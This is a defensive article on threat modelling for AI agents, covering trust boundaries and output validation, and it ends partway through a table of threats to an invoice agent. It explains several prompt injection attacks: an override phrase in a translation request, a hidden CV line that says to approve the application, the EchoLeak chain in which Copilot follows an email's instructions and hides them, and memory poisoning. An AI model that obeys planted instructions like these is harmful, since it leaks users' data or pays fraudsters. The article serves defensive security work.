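# Threat modelling for AI agents: where to place trust boundaries and why model output is treated as untrusted

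## What threat modelling is and what an AI agent is made of

Threat modelling means using a description of a system to work out what can go wrong with it and what to do about it. Software teams mostly do it at the design stage, working from a sketch of the system, because changes are harder to make once the code exists. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or paying an invoice, and ordinary software carries them out. Threat modelling applies to agents as it does to other software, but it is harder because the model chooses actions based on text, and much of that text may come from strangers.

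### Four questions

Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, organises threat modelling around four questions, and a threat model is the record of the answers. The team first asks "What are we working on?" and "What can go wrong?" It then asks what it is going to do about those problems and, once the work is over, "Did we do a good job?"

The wording of the four questions is deliberate. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, objects to changing the first question to "What are we building?" because that version can lead a team to analyse the whole system, including finished parts that nobody plans to touch. The second, "What can go wrong?", lets an executive or an intern join in without first settling what counts as a threat. The third allows answers other than a fix, since a team can also remove the risky feature, accept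 the risk or transfer it to someone else. The fourth began as a mechanical check (is there a diagram, did we find threats, did we file the bugs) and grew to cover whether the effort was worth it. Braiterman, Shostack and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, ask whether the team did a "good enough" job, which Shostack thinks helps beginners but loses some of the long-term perspective.

None of this depends on the technology. Dandy argues in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption* that this holds for language models too, but grants that the question "What can go wrong?" needs some new prompts for them, such as the PHANTOM-B checklist from Shostack's firm.

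### Drawing the system

Teams usually answer the first question with a data flow diagram, a drawing of a system's parts and the data that moves between them. The notation dates from the 1970s, and boundaries were added later. Shostack + Associates' *Data Flow Diagrams 3.0* sets out the current version, which has five symbols. A rectangle represents an external entity, meaning a person or code outside the team's control. A rounded rectangle represents a process, parallel lines a data store, arrows the movement of data, and a dashed closed shape a boundary.

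It is easy to draw a data flow diagram badly. In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article on Microsoft's method, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues diagram a system that collects accounting files from a sales force. Their first diagram shows data going into an analysis database but nobody reading it. A designer might call the readers out of scope, but whoever reads the sales figures matters a great deal to an attacker, so the second diagram includes them. They also warn against "psychokinesis", which means showing data going straight from a user's head to a disk, when some process always carries it.

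Once the diagram is done, the team asks what can go wrong at each element. Microsoft's STRIDE checklist covers six kinds of threat, each of which violates a property the system should have. The examples below adapt those in Mozilla's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools* to an online shop.

| Threat | Property under attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A fake login page collects a customer's password, and the thief logs in as that customer. |
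| Tampering | Integrity | A buyer edits a hidden field in the checkout form and lowers the price. |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A user deletes an order, denies it, and no log shows otherwise. |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The shop goes live with a secret key readable in its page code. |
| Denial of service | Availability | Someone sends heavy search queries until the site stops responding. |
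| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary customer guesses the address of the admin page and gets in. |

Hernan and colleagues' scheme sets out which of six threats apply to each type of system element, so analysts have a finite list to check. Data flows and data stores face tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. External entities face spoofing and repudiation, and processes face all six.

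Filling in every cell does not prove that the whole system is secure. Hernan and colleagues say nobody can show that components which each resist spoofing will still resist it once they are joined. They add that threats often appear only then, when one component breaks an assumption that another relied on. This matters for agents because they consist largely of such connections between components.

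### Boundaries, with or without "trust"

Most arguments about agent security are about where to draw the dashed boundary. Shostack (2026), in *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, notes that people use "boundary" to mean the conceptual location, the policy that should hold there, or the technical system that enforces the policy. A usable threat model states all three. One of his examples is the incident at Codecov, a company whose upload script ran inside customers' build pipelines (the automated systems that compile and test code). The script could connect to arbitrary hosts and read the pipeline's secrets. For the connections, the location is the edge of the pipeline, the policy is that nothing inside may connect out, and a firewall could enforce it. Shostack calls that policy pretty simple and says that protecting the secrets may be harder.

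For two decades the usual term was "trust boundary". Hernan and colleagues define it as the border between trusted and untrusted elements, but call it perhaps the most subjective symbol on the diagram. They note that you may trust your dentist with your teeth and still not want them changing your spark plugs. Shostack had been uneasy about the phrase for a while. In Shostack + Associates' *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* he traces it through textbooks, finds that a standard 2002 textbook lacks it but the 2003 edition has it, and asks what anyone would lose by dropping the word "trust". Kim Wuyts, a co-author of the manifesto, replied that "trust" includes privacy, which "security" tends to leave out.

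Shostack now says "boundary" instead of "trust boundary" because some of his students "stayed hung up on the meaning of trust" and never got to the engineering. The second edition of his textbook, which Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling* announced in August 2026 for publication in February 2027, uses the shorter term and has a new chapter on the subject.

The research literature on agents suggests the students had a point. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a design for passing authority between agents, lists as "trust boundaries" things the attacker cannot do, such as forging a cryptographic signature. These are assumptions about an adversary, so they can't be drawn on a diagram as a place with a rule and a mechanism that enforces it. Most writers on agents still use the term "trust boundary", so it helps to check what location, rule and mechanism they have in mind.

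### One turn of an agent

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that call tools in a loop on a user's behalf. In one example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The first turn goes roughly like this.

1. The orchestrator, which is ordinary code, assembles the context: everything the model will get as input. That includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and whatever has happened so far.
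2. The model produces text. In this case the text contains a structured request that names the email search tool and gives the search terms.
3. The orchestrator parses the text and picks out the request, known as a tool call.
4. The tool runs. Code searches the mailbox, using whatever access the agent holds.
5. The orchestrator adds the result, including the text of the matching emails, to the context, and the next turn starts.

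The loop ends when the model outputs an answer with no tool call. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) treats this loop as the core logic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Nothing happens in the world between the second step and the fourth. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own"; the developer's code or Anthropic's servers perform the operation. People who say an agent "deleted the files" skip this part. The model produced a string, and a program somebody wrote, which could have rejected the string, accepted it and deleted the files.

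A more complex agent may also have a retrieval store, which is a collection of documents it searches for relevant passages, and a memory that carries notes from one session to the next. It may also exchange messages with other agents. Some agents create sub-agents to handle parts of a task, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

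All of this fits the five symbols. The user is an external entity, the orchestrator and the tools are processes, and the retrieval store and the memory are data stores. The model is also a process, though a team that rents its model from another company might reasonably draw it as an external entity, since the team doesn't control the code. The same goes for other people's agents. The system prompt is text that travels along an arrow into the model, like everything else the model reads.

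*AGATE* (2026), a defence that intercepts agents' tool calls, groups the parts into three layers: the model's context, the "harness" (another word for the orchestrator) and the host's assets, which are files, credentials, processes and outside destinations. It judges security by what happens to the assets. This is sensible because text in the context does no harm to the files until the harness acts on it.

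### Injected instructions and confused deputies

Many arrows end in the context. The emails in the fifth step came from whoever chose to write to the user, and they are now in the context alongside the developer's instructions.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) discusses an example posted by Riley Goodside, who told GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French. The passage was an instruction to ignore the directions above it and give a taunt as the translation, and GPT-3 produced the taunt. In a translation app, where the developer writes the first instruction and the user supplies the passage, the same attack would let the user overrule the developer. This is direct injection, in which the attacker types into the conversation.

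In indirect injection, the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it, without taking part in the conversation. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) describes the attack and demonstrates it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, database records and the responses of other software as places where an attacker can leave such text. Anyone who knows the user's address can therefore try this attack on the email-summarising agent. Filtering out the malicious text is hard because an agent often has to follow instructions in what it reads, such as those in a tool's documentation.

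Long before language models, security engineers had a name for this kind of problem. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to act on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, SYSX, so the operators gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost the billing records.

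Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse file names in other directories, since users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse the SYSX directory, because somebody with proper access might want output in it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but that wasn't the only sensitive file. The code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when the operators granted the licence. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given write. Hardy favours using capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a token for the output file, so a user without a token for the billing file can't name it as the output file.

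An agent that reads email is in the same position as the compiler, except that an attacker can control more of what it does. Hardy's user could supply only a file name, and the compiler's code fixed what would happen to it, whereas someone who injects a prompt can also supply the action. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses carefully worded requests to have the agent alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because the agent had permission to take those actions.

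### Least privilege and the trusted computing base

The oldest advice for limiting such damage is the principle of least privilege, from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason is that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Computer security courses still teach the principle from the original text, as Levchenko (2017) does in *Principles*.

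Hardy's compiler violated least privilege because it needed to write only one file in SYSX but had permission to write to the whole directory. A narrower permission would have protected the billing records. However, least privilege only limits the damage a confused deputy can do and doesn't prevent the confusion. A user could still have named the statistics file and made the compiler overwrite it, as Hardy points out to anyone hoping to manage without capabilities.

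It is also harder to decide which privileges an agent needs, because its task isn't known in advance. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs beforehand. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs access to that page and the right to write in its comment box, but nothing else in the user's session. Nobody could have specified those privileges before the user typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different set of privileges, and its context now holds text from the page, which a stranger may have written.

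The components that enforce these limits belong to the trusted computing base, the set of components that must function correctly for a system's security to hold. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. "Trusted" here means that everyone relies on these components, whether or not they deserve that trust. Engineers try to keep the base small so that there is less to get right.

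Writers on agents disagree about whether the model belongs in the trusted computing base. *AGATE* and *Bounded Agents* build theirs from conventional software, such as the code that decides on requests and the records of what a person approved, and *AGATE* disregards a model's own statement that an action is safe. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the system prompt in the base, but has developers validate everything the model outputs before any of it runs. The two positions are closer than they look, because someone who replaced the weights would control the agent, while someone who sent it an email could only influence what the unaltered weights produce. Christodorescu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They describe the base as something an attacker cannot influence, but observe that in many deployed agents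 the model has become a central part of it even though nobody can guarantee the model's behaviour.

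## Why a model's output is treated as untrusted input

Nobody can guarantee a model's behaviour, partly because of how it receives input. A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents, explains that the system prompt, the user's message, retrieved documents and tool results all arrive in this sequence with no enforced boundary between them. Developers add markers to show where a user's turn begins or a document ends, and training makes models give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are also tokens, and a model's response to them is a learned tendency that no other program enforces.

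Anyone who can write into the context can therefore influence the output. A program that takes that output as input can't tell which parts a stranger influenced, so it has to check all of it, just as a website checks what visitors type into a form. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, compares passing output on unchecked to giving users indirect access to extra functions.

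A model's output is treated as untrusted even if injected instructions rarely succeed. If a model ignored 99 of every 100 injected instructions, the one it followed would still reach the orchestrator as a tool call in the same format as those made for the user's requests. The output may also be wrong when no attacker is involved, which is another reason to check it.

### No parameterised query for prompts

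Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Many websites used to build database queries by pasting a visitor's text into a command written in SQL, the usual language for databases. A visitor who typed SQL into the "name" box could change the command and read or wipe the whole database. This attack is called SQL injection, and developers prevent it with parameterised queries. The developer sends the database a command with gaps, and the visitor's text fills the gaps as values, which the database engine never interprets as commands.

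In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against equating prompt injection with SQL injection, as many web developers do. Its post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, describes a recruiter's system in which a model scores each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. As in SQL injection, the system seems to have mistaken data for an instruction. But a database engine handles commands and values differently, so developers can enforce a separation between them. Developers can't enforce that separation in a model because, as David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'".

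Researchers have tried to make models distinguish instructions from data. They train models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, mark the data sections, or scan for attacks. In a post, David C thinks some of these measures make attacks harder, but says they all add the distinction on top of a technology that lacks it. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase, and of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. OWASP's 2026 guidance takes the same view and, according to Respan, finds no clean equivalent to a parameterised query.

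David C prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Capabilities can fix a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, because the compiler's code does the same thing every time. A model's actions depend on the text it reads, so an attacker's text can affect which of its permissions it uses and for what. David C concludes that developers can only make attacks less likely or less harmful. They should assume that an injection could do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do. If the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

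This argument is about guarantees, and David C hedges it, writing of "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly fix the problem. It doesn't show that attacks are common, and OWASP's incident data might suggest they are not. OWASP (2026) used real security incidents for the first time in the third version of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. It collected 7,714 and found enough detail to classify 6,639. Prompt injection stayed in first place, but only because a vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean attacks reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if few people were attacking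 or if victims didn't notice.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's practical advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Developers should instead assume that someone will fool the model, and limit what its output can reach.

### Checks at each sink

The right check on a model's output depends on the sink, which is the place where the output has an effect. OWASP calls leaving out this check improper output handling. The entry fell from fifth to tenth in OWASP's 2026 list, although its scope grew, and Invicti attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent. OWASP's general rule, from the 2025 text, is to treat the model like any other user and validate whatever it sends to the rest of the system.

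If a chat window in a web browser inserts model output containing JavaScript into the page unchanged, the browser may run the script inside the user's logged-in session. This attack is called cross-site scripting. The standard defence is contextual encoding, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in the page, such as the angle brackets around HTML tags, with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters. This happens before the output goes into the page. The encoding has to suit the destination, because the characters that have a special meaning in a web page differ from those in a database query.

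Encoding doesn't stop data from leaking through images. Many models write their answers in Markdown, a simple formatting notation in which an image is little more than a web address. A browser requests that address as soon as it displays the answer, so any text the model has put in the address goes to whoever runs the server. Developers can remove images altogether or use a content security policy, a list of the places a site's pages may load things from. The site sends this list to the browser, which refuses to load anything from elsewhere. The 2026 additions to OWASP's entry include images that load automatically.

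A program should also strip escape codes from model output before printing it to a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Escape codes are character sequences that change colours or move the cursor. MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues software weaknesses, notes that they can clear the screen and draw a fake prompt, and that in some terminals they can run code.

Parameterised queries still protect a database if the model supplies only the values, such as a customer's name, but not if it writes the whole query, because then the command itself is untrusted. In one OWASP scenario, a user asks a chat-style database tool for a query that deletes every table, and the tool runs it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises against executing model-written SQL directly and recommends strict query builders, which assemble queries from parts the developer has approved. The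 permissions of the account that runs the query also matter. Respan describes an integration that is meant only to read data but connects with an account that can also update and delete it.

A shell, the program that carries out typed commands, is more dangerous. If model output goes straight into one, an attacker who influences the output can run programs on somebody else's machine. No encoding makes an arbitrary command safe, and the Isle of Man centre's rule is never to run output automatically. A coding agent can't follow that rule because running commands is much of its job, so its developers have to allow only certain commands or confine the shell to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. Code that nobody runs immediately also needs review. OWASP warns that models sometimes name software packages that don't exist, and a programmer who installs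 a package by that name may get malware.

When the email-summarising agent saves a file, the model supplies the file name. If the name includes the characters that mean "go up one folder", the file can be saved outside the intended folder and overwrite another file. To prevent this problem, known as path traversal, the code should work out the full path before writing anything and refuse any path outside the folder.

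The usual check for tool calls in general is a schema, a formal description of the fields a request must have and what each may contain. A date field accepts only dates, and a currency field accepts only codes on a list of permitted values (an allowlist). The orchestrator rejects any call that doesn't fit. Schema checks take little effort and catch many bad calls, including simple mistakes.

### When another model is the sink

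None of these checks works well when the output goes to another model. That model may act on any sentence, so there are no special characters to encode and no fixed grammar to test the output against. OWASP describes a chatbot that passes its responses unchecked to an extension. The extension also has administrative functions meant for a different, privileged model, and one of the chatbot's responses causes it to shut down for maintenance.

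Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, uses the term "trust inheritance" for the general fault of a later component accepting an earlier one's output without an independent check. The study sorts 41 recurring risks by mechanism. Most of the evidence comes from text-only tests that Schwarz ran in August and September 2025 on models including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the providers' default settings and a fresh session for each trial.

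Schwarz found that the models often inferred an intention from disguised or indirect wording and then produced a plan or nearly working code that nobody had explicitly requested. They then used intermediate results, such as a decoded message or an inferred rule, as if someone had authorised them. In several tests, the configurations that were better at recovering a hidden meaning were also more likely to turn it into something usable, though Schwarz reports exceptions.

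In these tests, Schwarz connected no tools and executed none of the output, so the study shows a tendency in what models write and doesn't measure damage to a real system. The models are also old by now. The study still supports a good recommendation, which is to treat decoded or transformed text as untrusted until it has been checked again, and to put checks where a plan turns into a tool call or a memory. Transformation hides where text came from. Once a model has summarised a stranger's email, the summary reads like the model's own work, and the next component receives no obvious sign that it is untrusted.

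### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft that they could steal confidential data from Copilot by sending a single email. They called the attack EchoLeak, and the vulnerability is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone used it maliciously. Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings in June.

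Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from the public record. It crosses five boundaries.

1. **From the outside world into the mailbox.** The attacker's email is plain text with no attachment, so ordinary mail filters let it in. Microsoft also ran a classifier that looked for instructions aimed at the assistant. The email's wording resembles a request to its human recipient, and the classifier misses it.
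2. **From the mailbox into the context.** Some time later the employee asks Copilot a question about work. The retrieval step finds the email relevant and puts it in the context next to internal documents.
3. **From the context into the answer.** The model follows the email's instructions and writes confidential details into a web address in its answer. Copilot had a filter that removed external links, but Markdown has more than one way of writing a link and the filter missed one of them.
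4. **From the answer into the browser.** With an ordinary link, the employee would still have to click. The attacker has the model write an image instead, and the browser tries to load it as soon as the answer appears.
5. **From the browser back to the outside world.** Copilot's content security policy blocked images from unknown sites. However, it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of other web addresses. The browser sends its request to the Teams service, the service sends one to the attacker's server, and the confidential details arrive in the address.

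The email also instructs Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee sees at most a broken image. Leaks like this can go unnoticed, which is one reason to be careful with low incident counts.

The Teams service was also a confused deputy, although it contained no language model. Its place on the allowlist gave it a privilege, which it used for anyone who supplied an address. A team that had threat-modelled only the model would have missed this weakness.

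Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first known prompt injection to cause concrete theft of data from a production AI system, and say such attacks were largely theoretical before it. Simon Willison (2025) disputes the novelty, calling it an extended variant of an attack already seen "in a dozen different products", in which injected instructions make a model put private data into a link. EchoLeak's main addition was that the user didn't have to click. Willison's account is more useful to a designer because it treats the leak as a predictable result of giving a system private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out.

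Microsoft applied its fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips from incoming external content both embedded images and the link format it previously missed, and that Microsoft added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. The table lists these changes alongside their own proposals.

| Repair | Boundary it restores | Weakness |
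|---|---|---|
| Strip links and images from incoming mail (Microsoft) | Mailbox to context | Attackers can disguise instructions in other formats. |
| Keep outside mail out of answers about internal matters (optional at Microsoft) | Mailbox to context | Copilot misses some relevant mail. |
| Tag outside text as having no authority | Mailbox to context | The model has to respect the tags. |
| Allow only a safe subset of Markdown in answers | Context to answer | A permitted image can still load by itself. |
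| Tighten the content security policy | Browser to outside world | Any allowed service that fetches other addresses reopens the hole. |

Reddy and Gujral also rate eight defences against each step of the attack. They expect four, all of which act outside the model, to stop the zero-click leak: lists of permitted addresses, a strict content security policy, a proxy that loads only images with a valid signature, and human review of external content. They expect tagging, source restrictions and format rules to fail if used alone. They ran no experiments to test these ratings, which aren't entirely consistent with the rest of the paper. Elsewhere they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if the system never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects, yet they rate an internal-only default as failing to stop the leak, possibly because users can override a default.

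### Form and authority

The three filters that EchoLeak got past all checked form: the wording of an email, the syntax of a link, and the name of a website. Better filters might have caught this attack, and they are part of Microsoft's fix. But none of the three addressed the main question of whether an outsider's email should be able to cause internal documents to be sent anywhere.

Checking a request's form can't establish whether it was authorised. An agent that handles invoices might produce a call to its payment tool with every field the schema requires, a valid account number and a currency on the allowlist. If the instruction to pay came from a fraudster's email, the call is still unauthorised, and nothing in its format will reveal that. A check of form wouldn't have stopped Hardy's compiler either, since the name of the billing file was a valid file name.

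Code that checks whether a call is authorized has to know who the user is, what they are allowed to do and what they asked for this time. It may also need to know whose text was in the context. It can't rely on the model's output for any of these facts, because an attacker may have influenced that output. Under OWASP's 2026 guidance, as Respan describes it, privileged calls go through a policy engine, which is ordinary code with fixed rules that checks the intent and the arguments again when the call is about to run. Code can check an argument by, for example, comparing an amount with a limit, but intent is harder to check because a program has to turn the user's sentence into rules.

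David C prefers a simpler rule, which came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Nobody would let a random correspondent operate their payment system, so a model reading a random correspondent's email shouldn't have access to that system either. The rule doesn't require judging whether the email looks suspicious, but the system does have to track where its data came from.

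Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the email-summarising agent from finishing its task, since few people let strangers write files to their computers. The developer has to decide which parts of the action a stranger's text may affect. It is reasonable to let the emails affect the wording of the summary, but take the folder and file name from the user's request and have ordinary code block writes anywhere else.

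## A worked threat model of one agent

Deciding what a stranger's text may affect gets harder when the agent handles money. Suppose a company receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month in a shared mailbox and has an agent process them. Each new email starts a run. The agent looks up the supplier's contract and record, compares the invoice with them, asks a second agent to prepare the payment, and replies to the sender. It also keeps notes on each supplier in its memory. The second agent queues each payment, and a finance clerk must release it before any money leaves the company.

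### Parts and data flows

The team needs a diagram to answer "What are we working on?", but it helps to list what the system has to protect before drawing it. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (2026) recommends this order and warns that teams often neglect abstract assets such as correctness and users' trust. Here the assets are the company's money, the suppliers' bank details, the prices in the contracts, the accuracy of the supplier records and the suppliers' goodwill.

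The diagram should show the system as it really runs, which may differ from the design documents. It has these parts:

- External entities: the people who send email to the mailbox, the finance clerks, the company that runs the model, and the bank.
- Data stores: the mailbox, the contracts, the supplier records and the memory.
- Processes: the orchestrator, a program that extracts text from PDF invoices, the tools, and the payment agent. The tools look up contracts and supplier records, save notes, send email and pass requests to the payment agent. That agent has its own model and orchestrator, and another team maintains it.

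The orchestrator, the tools and the PDF program run on one server, the host machine.

For each flow, the team asks who could have written the data, what the receiver does with it, and what checks it goes through on the way. The answers below describe a first draft of the design, before anyone has looked for threats.

| Data | Boundary | Who could have written it | What the receiver does | Check |
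|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and invoice text | Content to context | Anyone who knows the address | The orchestrator adds it to the context | Spam filter |
| Clerk's instructions | Content to context | A finance clerk | The orchestrator adds them to the context | Login |
| The whole context | Context to model | Every author in this table | The model produces its next output | None |
| Tool call | Model output to orchestrator | The model, influenced by anything in the context | The orchestrator parses it and starts a tool | Schema |
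| Search terms | Orchestrator to tool | The model | The tool searches with the agent's credentials | Permissions of those credentials |
| Reply to the sender | Orchestrator to tool | The model | The email tool sends it to the address the model gives | None |
| Contracts and supplier records | Tool result to context | Staff and suppliers | The orchestrator adds them to the context | None |
| Notes | Session to memory | The model | The orchestrator adds them to later contexts | None |
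| Payment request | Agent to agent | The model | The payment agent prepares a payment | Schema |
| Status report | Agent to agent | The payment agent's model | The orchestrator adds it to the context | None |
| Queued payment | Orchestrator to tool, in the payment agent | The payment agent's model | The bank pays it | Clerk's review |
| PDF file | Tool to host machine | Anyone who knows the address | A program on the server opens it | Malware scan |

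Teams easily get the authorship question wrong, because data stored inside a company often has an outside author. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a defence for agents with one fixed job, divides tools into trusted retrieval, untrusted retrieval and action. It counts retrieval as trusted if the company's own system fully controls it, and its examples for an email agent are fetching contacts and fetching drafts. A contract store would seem to pass that test even though suppliers' lawyers wrote some of the clauses. A saved draft may also contain outside text if it quotes the stranger's message it replies to.

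*Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It* (Stevens, 2026) describes a similar agent that reads support tickets, queries a database and sends email. Text from outsiders reaches it through the tickets, the document store and database fields that customers fill in. Stevens observes that each tool usually has an owner and an access review, but often nobody owns the chain from a customer's ticket through a query to an outgoing email.

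The agent's earlier output is another source. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) counts it as an input to the context, along with the user's prompt, tool results and memory records. For instance, an invoice summary that the agent wrote early in a run is still in the context when the model requests a payment.

The "None" beside "Context to model" is the hardest to replace. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes the component that assembles the context as the system's trust boundary, and Microsoft calls prompt assembly "a first-class security boundary". Both put the boundary in the right place, but the component in *Silent Egress* only merges the text and applies no rule there. The team can add one by having the orchestrator leave out data such as bank details that the model doesn't need and contracts with other suppliers. This also limits what the model's provider receives.

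The same concern applies to tools that other companies run. *ToolMinimize* (2026), a paper on removing unnecessary private data from tool calls, describes the boundary between agent and tool as "semi-trusted" because the tool's operator is a separate party with its own data policies. That description fits a hosted email service better than a lookup program on the company's own server, so the diagram should show who operates each tool.

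Notes are risky because they outlast the email that prompted them. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes an attack in which one or a few ordinary exchanges lead an agent to save an attacker's preference. The agent retrieves that preference in a later task, and it changes which tools the model picks. Keeping the system's policies in a separate, protected part of memory doesn't prevent this, since the attacker's text goes into the user's part and still influences the plan. *MemLineage* (2026), a defence for agent memory, signs each entry with the key of its writer, which may be the user, the agent, or another agent or tool with permission to write. The first draft of the invoice agent doesn't even record which email a note came from.

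### Comparison with a published list

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers relevant to the security of agents like OpenClaw, which can run programs on a user's machine and accept add-ons from outside developers. It identifies seven boundaries, which only partly match the invoice agent's eight.

| *Clawed and Dangerous* | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| User and agent | Content to context (the clerk's instructions) |
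| Content and agent | Content to context; context to model; tool result to context |
| Planning and execution | Model output to orchestrator |
| Agent and tool | Orchestrator to tool |
| Runtime and host | Tool to host machine |
| Memory and future sessions | Session to memory |
| Supply chain and organisation | None |
| None | Agent to agent |

Chen and colleagues place a single trust boundary between content and agent. We divide it into three for the invoice agent because the team can take a different measure at each one. The team can filter incoming mail at the first, limit what else goes into the context at the second, and record where each tool result came from at the third.

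They also give the user a separate boundary, because a request in ordinary language may be ambiguous and a misunderstanding alone can do harm. *ToolMinimize* treats the same boundary as trusted, since the user chooses to use the agent. These views are compatible, because an honest clerk can still write "pay everything overdue" and forget that two of the invoices are in dispute. The invoice agent rarely takes typed instructions, so one row is enough for it, but a chat assistant would need more.

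Chen and colleagues treat manipulation between agents as a type of failure and don't give it its own boundary. The invoice agent's diagram needs a boundary between it and the payment agent because a different team maintains the payment agent, and the two teams have to agree on what to check there.

The invoice agent's list is missing a boundary for the supply chain. All eight of its boundaries lie on the path of a single run, but an add-on enters the company when somebody installs or updates it. The PDF program came from an outside developer, so the team adds a ninth boundary, from the supply chain to the organisation.

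Research covers these places unevenly. The boundary between content and agent appears in 17 of the 50 papers, and the one around registries and supply chains appears in 2. Of the twelve defences that Chen and colleagues compare, eleven at least partly control tool calls and none explicitly protects stored memory, though *MemLineage* appeared two months after their search ended. A team building the invoice agent will therefore find many designs to copy for tool calls but few for the agent's notes and add-ons.

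### Ten threats

For the second question, "What can go wrong?", it helps to write every threat in the same form. Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* gives the sentence pattern that AWS uses internally, which names the source of the threat, what that source needs beforehand, what it does, the impact, and the assets harmed. One threat to the invoice agent would read: "A fraudster who knows the mailbox address and the name of a supplier can send an invoice with new bank details, which leads to a payment to the fraudster's account, negatively impacting the company's funds."

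The table shortens such sentences and adds answers to the third question, what the team will do about each threat.

| Threat | Boundary | Consequence | Mitigation | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice announces new bank details | Content to context | The company pays a fraudster | Code takes the account number from the supplier record | The fraudster also deceives the clerk who updates the records |
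| Hidden text in an invoice asks for a copy of a contract | Content to context | A competitor learns the company's prices | Replies follow fixed templates and go to the address on record | A template field, such as a reference number, can carry a little data |
| The model's provider suffers a breach | Context to model | Strangers obtain invoices and contracts | The orchestrator leaves out bank details and unrelated contracts | The provider still receives what the task requires |
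| The model misreads an amount | Model output to orchestrator | The company overpays | Code compares the amount with the contract price | Errors within the permitted margin get through |
| The model requests another supplier's contract | Orchestrator to tool | One supplier's terms affect another's payment | Code limits lookups to the supplier named on the invoice | An impostor can still trigger lookups for the supplier it imitates |
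| A contract clause reads like an instruction to skip checks | Tool result to context | The agent accepts charges that nobody agreed to | Code reads prices from fields that staff filled in | Staff enter a price wrongly |
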